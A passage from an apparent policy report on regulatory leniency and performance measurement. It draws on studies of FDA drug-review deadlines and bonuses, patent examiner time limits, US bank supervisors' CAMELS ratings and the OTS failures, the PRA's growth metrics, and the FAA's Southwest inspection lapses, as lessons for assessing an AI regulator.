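One disagreement is over which drugs count as near-deadline. Douglas Throckmorton, then a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's corrected data, only 88 of 314 drugs (28%) were in that group. The two sides may have used different deadlines. If the FDA sends an application back with questions and approves it a year later, the drug misses the deadline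 for the first submission but may meet the one for the second round. If Carpenter used the first deadline, his comparison group would include many drugs that had been through an extra round of review. The extra scrutiny might have made those drugs safer, which would support Carpenter's conclusion, but they would be a poor guide to what happens when a reviewer takes two more weeks.

Researchers outside both camps have found a similar pattern in later drugs. Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as the rest (95% confidence interval about 1.2 to 3). Drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others. Fast reviews were therefore not dangerous in themselves,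 probably because the clearest applications are also the quickest to assess. The extra safety events seem to come from difficult applications that reach the deadline before reviewers have finished assessing them.

Even if the deadline caused the whole gap in the corrected 2008 figures, 85% of the drugs approved near the deadline had no severe problem, and the data would not show which of the other approvals a later deadline would have prevented. A new warning also does not mean that the FDA should have refused the drug. Many drugs with black box warnings stay on the market because they do more good than harm when doctors know the risk.

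The mistake may often have been in the label. Reviewers usually settle the wording of a drug's label at the end of a review, when the deadline is closest. In a 2003 survey by the government's inspector general, FDA staff worried about a rush to finalise labels and about having too little time to consult outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Within the deadline years, the near-deadline drugs also seemed less likely to go before one, but that result was significant in only one of two models. If labels are the problem, the right decision in many cases would have been to approve the drug with a stronger warning, though approving it with too weak a label still counts as a false approval.

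None of these studies can measure false refusals. Carpenter and colleagues left out drugs the FDA did not approve, partly because they lacked consistent records. They also suspected that a refusal just before a deadline often only returns the work to the company and carries much less risk to the FDA's reputation. A reviewer who has run out of time could meet the target by sending a good drug back with more questions, and patients would wait longer for it without anyone recording a safety problem.

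### The gains from faster access

Patients also benefit when a good drug arrives earlier. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated the value of the extra months that drugs were on sale because of the user-fee laws. They put the gain at $7–20 billion for consumers and $7–11 billion for drug companies, together equivalent to 140,000–310,000 years of life. They estimated the harm at no more than about 56,000 years of life, using worst-case assumptions about drugs that companies submitted under the new laws and later withdrew for safety reasons.

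The life-years on the benefit side are dollars converted at $100,000 per year of life, including the companies' profits, rather than a count of patients who lived longer. Without the profits, the gain falls to between 70,000 and 200,000 life-years, which is still more than the highest estimate of the harm. That estimate excludes drugs that stayed on the market with a new warning, so the true upper limit could be higher. Even so, the margin is wide enough that the user-fee laws as a whole probably did more good than harm.

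Philipson and colleagues estimated the value of the whole arrangement, including the reviewers the fees paid for, while Carpenter looked at the last weeks before the deadline, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The extra staff might have produced most of the gain and the deadline most of the harm. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may still have done more good than harm.

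If the deadline caused the entire difference between 5% and 15% in the corrected 2008 figures, there would be ten additional severe problems for every 100 near-deadline drugs. The deadline would then be worth having if, on average, getting ten drugs early did more good than one severe problem did harm. Getting a cancer drug with no alternative a few months earlier could well meet that condition, but getting the tenth drug for mild hay fever earlier probably could not.

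Other studies used reports of patients' reactions to drugs instead of regulatory events. Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008) found no significant link between faster reviews and the number of serious adverse reactions after adjusting for how new each drug was and how widely doctors prescribed it. Mary Olson's *The Risk We Bear* (2008) used the same kind of reports and found a higher number of serious reactions for drugs with shorter reviews. Doctors report only a fraction of the reactions they see and cannot be certain that the drug caused them, so small differences in method can change the result.

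The drug studies show that deadlines change the timing of approvals. Some hurried approvals plausibly led to harm, but the size of that effect is uncertain, and the best estimate of overall benefits and harms favours the faster system.

### A cleaner test with patent examiners

Drug studies cannot easily separate the effects of a hurried review from those of a difficult drug. The US patent office provides a better test, because it gives examiners a set number of hours for each application and reduces that number whenever it promotes them. Promotion does not change the quality of the inventions they review, so the same examiner does the same kind of work in less time.

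Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions, each of which reduced the time they were allotted to review an application. After each promotion, the examiners searched less for earlier inventions that might rule out a patent, made fewer rejections based on them and granted more patents. The additional patents were of below-average quality. Experience might also make an examiner more generous, but Frakes and Wasserman could separate the two effects because experience builds up gradually, whereas the allotted time drops on the day of the promotion.

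This is stronger causal evidence than anything in the drug studies, and it shows that lack of time alone can make an agency more lenient, since nobody rewarded these examiners for saying yes. But the direction of the effect depends on who has the burden of proof. US law entitles an applicant to a patent unless the examiner can show a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time to find one has to grant the patent. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe and works, so an FDA reviewer who runs out of time can call the proof incomplete and send the application back.

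An assessor of an AI regulator should therefore find out what happens by default when a review is unfinished. If hospitals may use the X-ray software unless the regulator objects, shorter reviews will tend to let more flawed products through. If the company must first satisfy the regulator, shorter reviews may also lead to more refusals and requests for information. In both cases the regulator would report meeting its target.

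### Vouchers and bonuses in 2026

The FDA recently tried two ways to review drugs much faster than its deadlines require. In June 2025, under then commissioner Marty Makary, it announced priority vouchers that aimed to cut a review from 10–12 months to one or two. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, such as meeting a large unmet medical need, affordability or moving production to the US. Voucher holders could submit their evidence in stages and had more contact with FDA staff, and a council of senior officials discussed each case. The legal standard for approval stayed the same.

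By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. The approved drugs included the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss and a drug for advanced pancreatic cancer. If these products work as well as the FDA believes, patients benefited considerably from the early access. The cancer drug is weaker evidence for the vouchers, because its review took about as long as it would have under the FDA's existing scheme for breakthrough cancer treatments.

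It is far too early to judge whether the 12 approvals were safe. Even if none of the drugs ever has a severe problem, the true rate of such problems could still be as high as 22%, which is higher than the rate for near-deadline drugs in Carpenter's corrected data. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

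Apart from the concern about haste, critics asked whether the FDA had favoured companies that met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering their prices. Officials who can choose which companies get fast decisions could offer speed in exchange for concessions, and average review times would not reveal such deals.

Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the vouchers. The agency has awarded none since Makary left in May, and its career scientists are again in charge of the timetable for the nine drugs still in the scheme. The health department disputes the report and says the pilot continues while the FDA considers comments from a public hearing in June.

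The other experiment pays the reviewers themselves. In late February 2026 Makary told staff about cash bonuses for those who complete drug reviews ahead of schedule, and said that "usually everybody loves money". An official said the size of a bonus would depend on "weighted time savings" and on the quality and complexity of the work (Gioino, 2026, *‘Usually everybody loves money’*). The FDA said it would not change its review criteria, standards of evidence or quality safeguards. Under the user-fee laws the agency as a whole had gained from meeting its goals, but neither it nor the companies had ever paid individual reviewers for speed.

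A deadline pressures a reviewer mainly in the last weeks, and may never do so if the review is going well. A bonus for time saved makes every additional day of checking cost the reviewer money, even on easy applications that would have met the deadline anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar case, in which a builder neglected the details once the owner paid extra for speed. The FDA's scheme differs because it also pays for quality, and the bonus might do no harm if the agency could measure quality well.

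The FDA planned to pay the bonuses every quarter. Within three months a supervisor can check that a review is complete and well argued, but the withdrawals and warnings that Carpenter counted can take years to appear. A reviewer could therefore collect the full bonus for a review that looked careful, even if the drug later left the market. The terms made public so far do not specify how the FDA would score quality or how much quality would count relative to time saved.

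The first payments were due in August 2026 at the earliest, three months after Makary left, and it is unclear whether any reviewer has received one. The FDA is also short of reviewers. It had lost about a fifth of its employees by March 2026 and still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). In 2008, Carpenter advised Congress to fund enough staff and to consider the quality of reviews as well as their speed. The current user-fee law expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA has already published proposed goals for the following five years, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*.

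## What bank supervision shows about pleasing the supervised

US banks can choose between several supervisors, and some of those supervisors lose income when a bank leaves. Drug companies also pay fees to the FDA, but they cannot take an application to a rival US agency. Banking is therefore a good place to find out whether regulators are more lenient when they need to keep companies happy.

### Ratings, charters and fees

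Bank supervisors send examiners to read a bank's files, review its loans and question its managers. The examiners then give the bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5. The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and each also gets its own rating. A 1 or 2 means few significant concerns. A worse rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and make it harder for the bank to get approval for a merger or a new branch.

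A bank's charter, the licence it operates under, determines who supervises it. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. A bank with a state charter answers to that state's banking department and a federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Until 2011 there was also a charter under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) for thrifts, which are savings institutions that mostly lend for homes.

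These charters used to allow different kinds of business, but most of those differences are gone. Agarwal and colleagues report that many commentators think banks now choose between charters mainly by cost and by how accessible they expect the supervisor to be. State banking departments advertise their accessibility. They charge fees in proportion to a bank's assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for examinations.

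The OTS depended on fees even more. Charges on thrifts supplied about 87% of its operating funds, according to the Office of Thrift Supervision's *1999 Performance Report 2000 Performance Plan* (2000). Thirteen institutions held more than half of the industry's assets, and the plan warned that major charter changes would materially reduce the base for these charges. The agency also promoted its charter. In the Office of Thrift Supervision's *Fiscal 2007 Annual Report* (2007), its director described taking a new information booth to industry conferences and talking to executives about the charter's value. The fees also gave the agency some incentive to be strict. A troubled thrift paid more than a healthy one of the same size, so a downgrade could bring in extra money if the thrift stayed under OTS supervision.

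Supporters of this system argue that competition between supervisors removes unnecessary rules and gives banks some protection from an overbearing supervisor. Critics, including Arthur Burns when he chaired the Federal Reserve in 1974, have warned that supervisors may compete by being lax. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, became a thrift in 2007. The official inquiry into the financial crisis linked the move to the OCC's closer scrutiny of Countrywide's property appraisals and to the Federal Reserve's dislike of one of the lender's riskier mortgage types.

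### The same bank under two supervisors

Comparing the ratings that different supervisors give would normally prove little, because banks choose their supervisors. If weak banks chose a lenient supervisor, its average rating could look as harsh as a strict supervisor's. The Riegle Act, a 1994 law, made the comparison more informative. It led state and federal supervisors to take turns examining state-chartered banks, to spare the banks two examinations in the same year. The supervisors alternated every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones, and neither the bank nor its condition determined whose turn it was.

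Agarwal and colleagues used this rotation to compare how two supervisors applied the same rules to the same bank, a method that assessors could adapt for AI. Their data cover 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Most were small, and those that alternated between a state and the FDIC had average assets of about $95 million. Only banks that were rated 1 or 2 at their last examination rotate, so the study concerns the point at which a bank that looked healthy begins to weaken.

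| Supervisors taking turns | Federal downgrades | State downgrades | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and states | 476 | 179 | 2.7 |
| FDIC and states | 3,189 | 2,102 | 1.5 |
| Both groups together | 3,665 | 2,281 | 1.6 |
| Both groups, downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 only | 1,886 | 844 | 2.2 |

Agarwal and colleagues report that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors also made 55% of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating worsened at federal examinations and partly recovered at state ones. On average, a federal examination worsened the rating by 0.095 points, about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's rating. The gap was largest for the management mark, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

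Banks also reported more overdue loans, more capital and lower profits under a federal supervisor. Agarwal and colleagues think federal examiners were making banks admit to bad loans and correct problems. They found no change in the banks' loan growth, so the stricter supervisor did not appear to restrict credit, at least in the short run. Some banks seem to have begun adjusting their figures in the six months before the federal examiners arrived.

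Bank supervisors are hard to judge by outcomes. A lenient supervisor's banks report fewer bad loans, partly because nobody has made them report more. A measure based on those reports would favour the lenient supervisor until the banks could no longer hide their losses.

The rotation itself had a similar effect. These banks had previously faced a federal examination every year. After the rotation began, their ratings improved by about 0.08 points compared with those of similar national banks and thrifts, they reported fewer bad loans, and their running costs fell relative to income. The reform therefore probably reduced red tape, as Congress intended, but it also made supervision more lenient.

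### Whether the stricter supervisor was right

A harsher rating may be wrong, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of their government bailout money, and where the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at deeper discounts. A state with a failure rate one standard deviation higher had a gap about 40% larger. When the researchers analyzed all the measures together, the link with failures disappeared, but the links with asset discounts and with the share of banks in severe distress remained.

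They also followed individual banks. A bank was more likely to become a "problem bank", rated 4 or 5, if federal examiners had rated it more harshly than state examiners had in the past. A one-standard-deviation increase in that gap was associated with a 40% higher chance. This held after they adjusted for the bank's average past rating and for how much the two supervisors disagreed in either direction.

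The result for individual banks is not fully independent, because supervisors also assign the 4 or 5 rating that marks a problem bank. An overly harsh federal examiner could therefore create both the early gap in ratings and the later "problem" rating. Failures and asset discounts do not have this weakness, but the study compares them only between states, which differ in many other ways. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved leniency caused the damage, and that the best number of problem banks is above zero because some risk-taking is useful.

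Agarwal and colleagues doubt that the two supervisors' different habits complement each other as a nurse's routine check and a doctor's fuller examination do. A nurse would not normally reverse a doctor's diagnosis, but the state supervisors' upgrades partly reversed the other supervisor's ratings. The gap also grew when the local economy was weak, which is when a bank most needs a thorough examination.

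### Why state supervisors were more lenient

The strongest explanation in the data was concern for the local economy. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider when state unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and falling house prices also widened it. A bad rating can lead to a bank's closure or its sale to an out-of-state rival, and a state official has more reason than a federal one to worry about losing local jobs and loans.

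States that spent a larger share of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, gave ratings closer to the federal ones. The number of examiners per bank and the budget per dollar of assets made no clear difference. This suggests that an assessor who only counts a regulator's staff could miss poor training or inexperience.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the "revolving door", the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there. They used online CVs to estimate how many state examiners later moved into finance. States where more examiners made this move were stricter, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The researchers interpret the moves as a sign of skilled staff. Examiners may also impress future employers by being thorough, in which case the hope of a bank job does influence them, but towards strictness.

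Agarwal and colleagues listed capture among the explanations in their first version, from January 2012, but by April 2013 they found no support for corruption. Fees remain a possible cause, because state supervisors were about 30% more lenient towards a bank one standard deviation larger than average, and larger banks pay more in fees. But larger banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand, and the study cannot separate these reasons. More new banks also set up in states with more lenient supervisors, as critics of charter competition would expect.

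### The state supervisors' reply

In a letter responding to the January 2012 version of the study, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) complained that nobody had consulted state supervisors and that the study was based on a misunderstanding of how they work. According to CSBS, state and federal examiners share information, attend each other's meetings with banks and usually settle the rating of a joint examination together. If so, it makes little sense to credit a rating to only one of them.

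This objection probably does not explain the result. Cooperation should pull the two sets of ratings together, so a persistent gap suggests the real difference in attitude is larger than the ratings show. The findings also stayed the same when Agarwal and colleagues left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which are usually examined jointly.

The letter's other main argument, that ratings require judgement and local officials know local conditions, is harder to dismiss. CSBS therefore rejected the assumption that the harsher rating must be correct. Suppose a town's largest employer, a factory, closes for six months. A state examiner might give the town's bank a mild rating because the factory is about to reopen, or because closing the bank would be painful. Either motive would produce more leniency when unemployment is high. The evidence on later distress suggests the second motive on average,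 but it cannot show which motive explains a particular rating.

The state supervisors also questioned whether federal agencies deserved their reputation for toughness, since none of the largest banks that taxpayers rescued had ever counted as a "problem". In November 2008 the OCC nearly had to close Citigroup's national banks because they were short of funds, yet Citigroup's liquidity rating was 3. When the head of the FDIC asked why, the head of the OCC replied that the rating was given in anticipation of the rescue they were meeting to approve. The rotation study provides no evidence about banks of that size, so federal supervisors may have been strict with small banks and lenient with very large ones.

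### A target for good ratings

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had a formal target for at least 90% of its thrifts to have a good CAMELS rating, meaning a 1 or 2, according to its *OMB FY 2008 Budget & Performance Plan* (2008). It reported 93% for the 2007 financial year and said it had met all its targets. The OTS classified this figure as an outcome measure, but it is an output because the agency's own examiners awarded the ratings. An examiner who leaves a weak thrift at 2 helps to meet the target. The White House budget office rated the OTS "Effective". The OCC had a similar target of 94% for national banks and reported 96%.

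One of the thrifts with a good rating was IndyMac, a California mortgage lender that failed in July 2008. American Banker's *Report on IndyMac Cites Issues at OTS* says the OTS kept IndyMac's rating at 2 until early that year and downgraded it only after the thrift had recorded substantial losses. The article describes the findings of the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009), which the law required because the loss was so large. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators ignored ills at IndyMac* says the OTS should have taken enforcement action more than two years before the failure, and puts the cost to the FDIC at $10.7 billion. ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators* reports that the OTS did not lower the rating far enough for the FDIC to act on its own until 1 July, ten days before IndyMac failed.

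About 773 of the 831 thrifts the OTS supervised (93%) counted toward its 90% target. It could have downgraded 25 more and still met the target, so there is little reason to think the target kept IndyMac's rating high. Fees are a more plausible motive, because losing a large thrift would have hurt the agency's income far more than one downgrade would have hurt its score. The examiners may also have believed that a thrift still making profits was sound.

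The target did more harm as a source of information. It counted every thrift equally, although some were thousands of times larger than others. Washington Mutual had assets of about $300 billion, almost a fifth of the industry's total, but downgrading it would have moved the score by about a tenth of a percentage point. Its collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. The Office of Thrift Supervision reported that only 2.8% of thrifts had a rating of 4 or 5 at the end of that month, up from 1.4% a year earlier. The count excluded thrifts that had already failed.

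### Finding problems without fixing them

The IndyMac examiners identified numerous problems, including the amount and poor quality of its unconventional mortgages, but the OTS "did not take aggressive action" to stop the problems from spreading. American Banker's *Downey Report Criticizes OTS Oversight* describes a similar case. In examinations from 2002 to 2006, OTS staff reported concerns about how heavily Downey, another large thrift, relied on risky mortgages, but they did not direct it to cut back. Downey later failed.

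According to Agarwal and colleagues, a congressional investigation largely blamed Washington Mutual's failure on delayed action that resulted from inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. They cite the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) for details of the dispute between the two agencies. The state supervisors objected to this example because no state had supervised Washington Mutual. They added that the FDIC had only backup powers over federally chartered institutions and that its own board had severely limited those powers.

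A regulator can therefore have a high detection rate and still fail. An assessor who tested only whether OTS examiners could recognise bad mortgages might have rated the agency well. Assessors also need to know how long each serious problem stayed open after examiners first recorded it, and what the regulator did when the company failed to fix it.

The OTS had once come close to measuring this. Its plan for 2000 included the share of thrifts rated 4 or 5 that faced enforcement or other supervisory action, leaving out those whose examinations had finished within the past 60 days. In 1999 the result was 13 out of 15. The 2008 plan no longer included this measure. It would not have covered IndyMac anyway, because it applied only to thrifts already rated 4 or 5 and IndyMac still had a 2. A better version would start when an examiner first records a serious concern.

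A sensible measure can weaken when the regulator writes its own definition of success. In 1999 one undercapitalised thrift missed a 150-day deadline for corrective action because OTS officials had agreed to wait while it raised money. The thrift recovered, so the delay may well have been wise. But the OTS then reworded the measure so that any delay with its deputy director's prior approval would count as a success.

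### Surveys after an examination

The OTS sent each thrift a survey after its examination and collected the answers itself. It did not survey depositors, just as the patients in the X-ray example were not surveyed. Its 1999 target was for 90% of the thrifts that replied to rate the value of the examination as satisfactory or better, and 98.4% did, after 98% in 1997 and 99% in 1998. Scores that high leave almost no room to distinguish a good year from a bad one.

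Such surveys can still reveal duplicated requests, poorly prepared examiners or confusing reports. But the Office of Thrift Supervision also used industry feedback to judge whether to combine examinations. The White House budget office had asked it to evaluate whether a single examination could cover both financial safety and consumer protection efficiently and effectively. The agency replied that the vast majority of the industry preferred the joint examination, and that it would need fewer staff. That answers the question about efficiency, but judging effectiveness would have required comparing the problems that joint and separate examinations found.

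The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) runs a broader survey once a year instead of after each visit. In August and September 2025 it wrote to 836 firms, and 438 (52%) replied. Firms said whether they agreed with statements about their relationship with the PRA, the clarity of its rules and its access to the right staff. Most scores fell slightly from 2024. This may be due more to a change in which firms answered than to any change in the service, because the PRA surveyed nearly twice as many firms and included all credit unions for the first time.

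How much a survey pressures an examiner depends on how managers use it. A single unhappy bank has little influence if managers read all the comments together once a year to improve the service. But if they include each bank's score in the appraisal of the examiner who visited it, that examiner has a personal reason to avoid downgrading the bank.

### The PRA's competitiveness and growth measures

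Unlike American banks, British banks cannot switch to a different domestic supervisor, but an international group can often choose which country to expand in. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has a secondary objective to support the UK's competitiveness and growth, and it has published measures of its progress for three years. The table shows some of these measures, taken from PRA (2026).

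| Measure | Previous figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms reporting an effective relationship with the PRA | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Firms saying the PRA's approach makes the UK attractive | 57.3% | 56.4% |
| New-firm applications closed within the legal deadline | 85% of 13 | 100% of 9 |
| Senior manager applications refused | 0 | 0 |
| Senior manager applications withdrawn | 60 | 31 |
| Major UK banks' core capital ratio | 15.0% | 14.7% |

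The PRA also counts the burdens it has removed. It deleted 37 reporting templates at the end of 2025 and says its changes that year cut firms' administrative costs by £65.9 million. These are real gains if nobody needed the data. The Treasury plans to shorten some legal deadlines, including the one for approving senior managers, which would fall from three months to two.

The PRA has good reason to publish all this. Firms know better than anyone whether a rule is clear or a form is pointless, and the secondary objective gives the public a right to ask what the PRA has done to advance it. The PRA argues that strong banks help make firms trust the UK, so it reports capital and liquidity alongside the survey results, much as the Environment Agency publishes its results alongside its permit times. The core capital ratio compares shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first, with the bank's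 risk-adjusted assets.

The list also includes independent assessments. In 2022 the International Monetary Fund judged that UK insurance supervision fully observed 17 of 24 international principles, largely observed six and partly observed one. The weakness of such reviews is that they are rare, and the next is due in 2026/27.

Capital ratios can also overstate a bank's health, because they don't reflect losses the bank has yet to recognise. The OTS reported in September 2007 that 99% of its thrifts were well capitalised, less than a year before IndyMac and Washington Mutual failed. The rotation study suggests that banks recognise more of their losses under a stricter supervisor. Even if the PRA's figures are sound, they do not show how many serious problems its supervisors found or how quickly the banks fixed them.

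It is also hard to tell from the number of refusals whether a regulator is lenient, because applicants often withdraw when they expect a refusal. The PRA closed 1,250 senior manager cases without refusing anyone, but 31 applicants withdrew. The year before, 60 withdrew out of slightly fewer cases. Withdrawals may have fallen because firms put forward better candidates or because the PRA asked fewer difficult questions. An assessor could find out by reading a sample of approved and withdrawn files from both years without knowing which year each came from.

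## What happened when the US aviation regulator treated airlines as customers

Unlike US banks, US airlines cannot switch to a rival safety regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nevertheless began in 2003 to describe the companies it oversees as its customers. In 2008, Congress heard that an FAA supervisor had let Southwest Airlines carry passengers in aircraft that had missed mandatory checks for cracks. Many people blamed the customer policy, but the evidence that it was to blame is weaker than the evidence of what went wrong at Southwest.

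### The Customer Service Initiative

Marion Blakey, then head of the FAA, announced the Customer Service Initiative in a speech in February 2003. She had heard "over and over" that different FAA offices gave different answers to the same question, according to Hertzler (2006), in *CSI*. She promised guidance and training to make decisions consistent, and said that customers could seek review of any inspector's decision, as far as Washington, "with no fear of retribution".

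According to a fact sheet from the FAA (2003), the programme built on efforts that had helped raise the agency's score in a national customer satisfaction index by nine points. AVweb's *…Provides Tools Of The Customer-Friendly Trade…* reported that staff received memos, checklists and a wallet card for checking whether they had considered "the customer and FAA perspectives".

The complaint about consistency was justified. *Aviation Safety* (2010), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, traces it through studies from 1996 and 1999. Of the 13 industry representatives GAO interviewed, 10 had seen the FAA decide similar cases differently. Hertzler, who worked in maintenance compliance, wrote that some firms paid thousands of dollars in fines because they were afraid to question an inspector's reading of the rules.

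An appeal went first to the field office manager, then to the regional office and finally to headquarters. The company had to cite the regulation and supply documents. The FAA had handled 350 appeals since February 2004 when it described the process in AviationPros' *FAA's Consistency and Standardization Initiative*. GAO counted more than 300 appeals against Flight Standards, the branch that inspects airlines. That branch issued over 6,000 approvals a day.

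Formal appeals were therefore rare. Companies may have had few complaints or been afraid to make them. GAO's expert panel named fear of retribution more often than any other obstacle, although GAO found no evidence that any retribution had taken place. If the initiative made inspectors more lenient, it probably did so through informal pressure and a change in attitude.

### Missed inspections at Southwest

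In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. The FAA later issued an airworthiness directive ordering airlines to inspect certain older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights once the aircraft had made 35,000. Airlines must ground any aircraft that does not comply with such a directive.

Southwest discovered on 14 March 2007 that it had missed some of these inspections, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008). The next day it told the FAA supervisor who oversaw its maintenance. He encouraged Southwest to report the violation through a voluntary disclosure programme, which would spare it any penalty, but did not tell it to ground the 46 aircraft.

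The FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March. Southwest stated that it now complied with the directive, but it kept flying the aircraft. The aircraft made 1,451 flights in the eight days after the first notification, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. Several landed more than once at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When Southwest eventually inspected them, it found fuselage cracks in five of them. The inspector general estimated that aircraft had flown in violation of the directive for up to nine months in total and carried six million passengers.

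The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) includes testimony from Bobby Boutris, an FAA inspector who had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance with directives since 2003. In early 2004 he wanted to open a formal investigation into the airline's engine records, but his supervisor allowed only a "letter of concern". In February 2007 he told Southwest that he would check its aircraft records during an inspection due to start on 15 March, which turned out to be the day of the disclosure. Boutris believes the airline searched its records because he was about to, in which case the coming inspection prompted the "voluntary" report.

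After Boutris objected to the flights, the FAA took him off oversight duties for five months over an anonymous complaint that nobody ever substantiated. The supervisor admitted he had let the aircraft fly, and the FAA moved him to another office. FAA reviewers had concluded by April 2007 that the supervisor was complicit, but the agency took no enforcement action against Southwest until November.

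Boutris and a colleague, Douglas Peters, took the case to Congress and to the federal office that handles whistleblower complaints. The FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million in March 2008, four weeks before the House hearing. The airline settled for $7.5 million a year later, according to the aviation news service FlightGlobal.

### What the inspector general found and what witnesses blamed

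The inspector general found an "overly collaborative relationship" between Southwest and the FAA office that oversaw it. One supervisor could accept and close a disclosure without a second opinion. An inspector had left the FAA and two weeks later become the Southwest manager who dealt with the agency. Southwest had violated four directives a total of eight times since December 2006, and the FAA had repeatedly accepted its promises to fix the problem. FAA inspectors had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with directives since 1999, and at the time of the disclosure they had not completed 21 key inspections in at least five years.

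The inspector general was more cautious about the customer policy, writing that the case "appears to illustrate" that the FAA's definition of its customer had a "pervasively negative, although unintended" effect on oversight. The report does not test this by comparing inspections before and after 2003, or across offices that took the policy more or less seriously.

Boutris told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the disclosure programmes had become ineffective since the initiative began, and that airlines constantly reminded inspectors that they were the customers. Airlines could use a feedback line to praise inspectors who went along with their wishes. He said Southwest managers had threatened to make a phone call to have him removed from overseeing the airline. He compared the policy to a speeding driver telling a police officer that he can't be given a ticket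 because he is a customer.

Other witnesses gave different explanations. Michael Mills, who had managed the office, said that more senior managers had protected a lenient supervisor. Testifying in *Critical Lapses in FAA Safety Oversight of Airlines*, Sabatini (2008), then the FAA's head of aviation safety, apologised to the public and blamed much of the failure on a feud between Mills and the supervisor that had split the office.

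The dates also suggest that the customer policy didn't start the neglect, because by 2003 inspectors had already gone four years without reviewing Southwest's compliance system. The policy could still have made the neglect harder to correct. An inspector who thinks an airline can get him reassigned will hesitate to press for an overdue review, and a manager who has heard that airlines are customers may be slow to support him. Boutris's account fits this explanation, but it is one inspector's account of one office.

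### Protecting a report and judging an inspector

The Southwest supervisor misused a programme that many safety experts value. According to Sabatini, airlines used to warn their employees against cooperating with the FAA and fixed their mistakes in private, so other airlines could not learn from them. Airlines reported more once the FAA offered protection. Some reports of wrongly installed equipment, for example, led to clearer information for mechanics at other airlines. Sabatini later told FRONTLINE's *The Cozy Relationship* that cooperation was the reason for the industry's "phenomenal safety record".

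The FAA was supposed to waive a penalty only if a disclosure met five conditions:

- The airline reported the violation immediately, before the FAA learned of it in another way.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not cast doubt on whether the airline was qualified to operate.
- The airline stopped the violation as soon as it discovered it.
- The airline was preparing a full solution, including an audit of its own to check that it worked.

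Southwest failed the fourth condition, and its repeated violations should also have raised questions about the fifth. The supervisor had broken the programme's rules, rather than following a lenient programme too closely.

The disclosure programme and the customer policy were separate, though people often treated them as one. The Washington Times (2008), for example, described self-disclosure as part of the Customer Service Initiative. Under the disclosure programme, an airline reports its own mistakes to the FAA in return for protection from a fine. The FAA learns about a danger it might have missed and can still ground the aircraft. A feedback line instead collects the airline's opinion of its inspector. If managers use that opinion to decide who oversees the airline, the airline gains some power over the person who decides whether its aircraft may fly. A regulator can protect airlines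 that disclose their mistakes without giving them that power.

The right of appeal is a reasonable safeguard as long as the reviewer decides on the evidence and the inspector suffers no harm for making an unpopular decision. The FAA recorded how many of its original decisions were upheld on appeal, but GAO found that in six years it had not measured whether the process made decisions fairer or more consistent, which was the initiative's main aim.

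### The Independent Review Team

After the hearing, the Transportation Secretary appointed a five-member Independent Review Team to examine the FAA. Two of its members, Stimpson and McCabe (2008), reported in *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* that the team found FAA staff clearly committed to safety and thought the voluntary disclosure programmes vital. But the team said the FAA had to follow the programmes' rules and that more senior staff should analyse the disclosures for patterns. It also warned against using the number of disclosures to measure performance, since a rise might mean more mistakes or more honesty about them.

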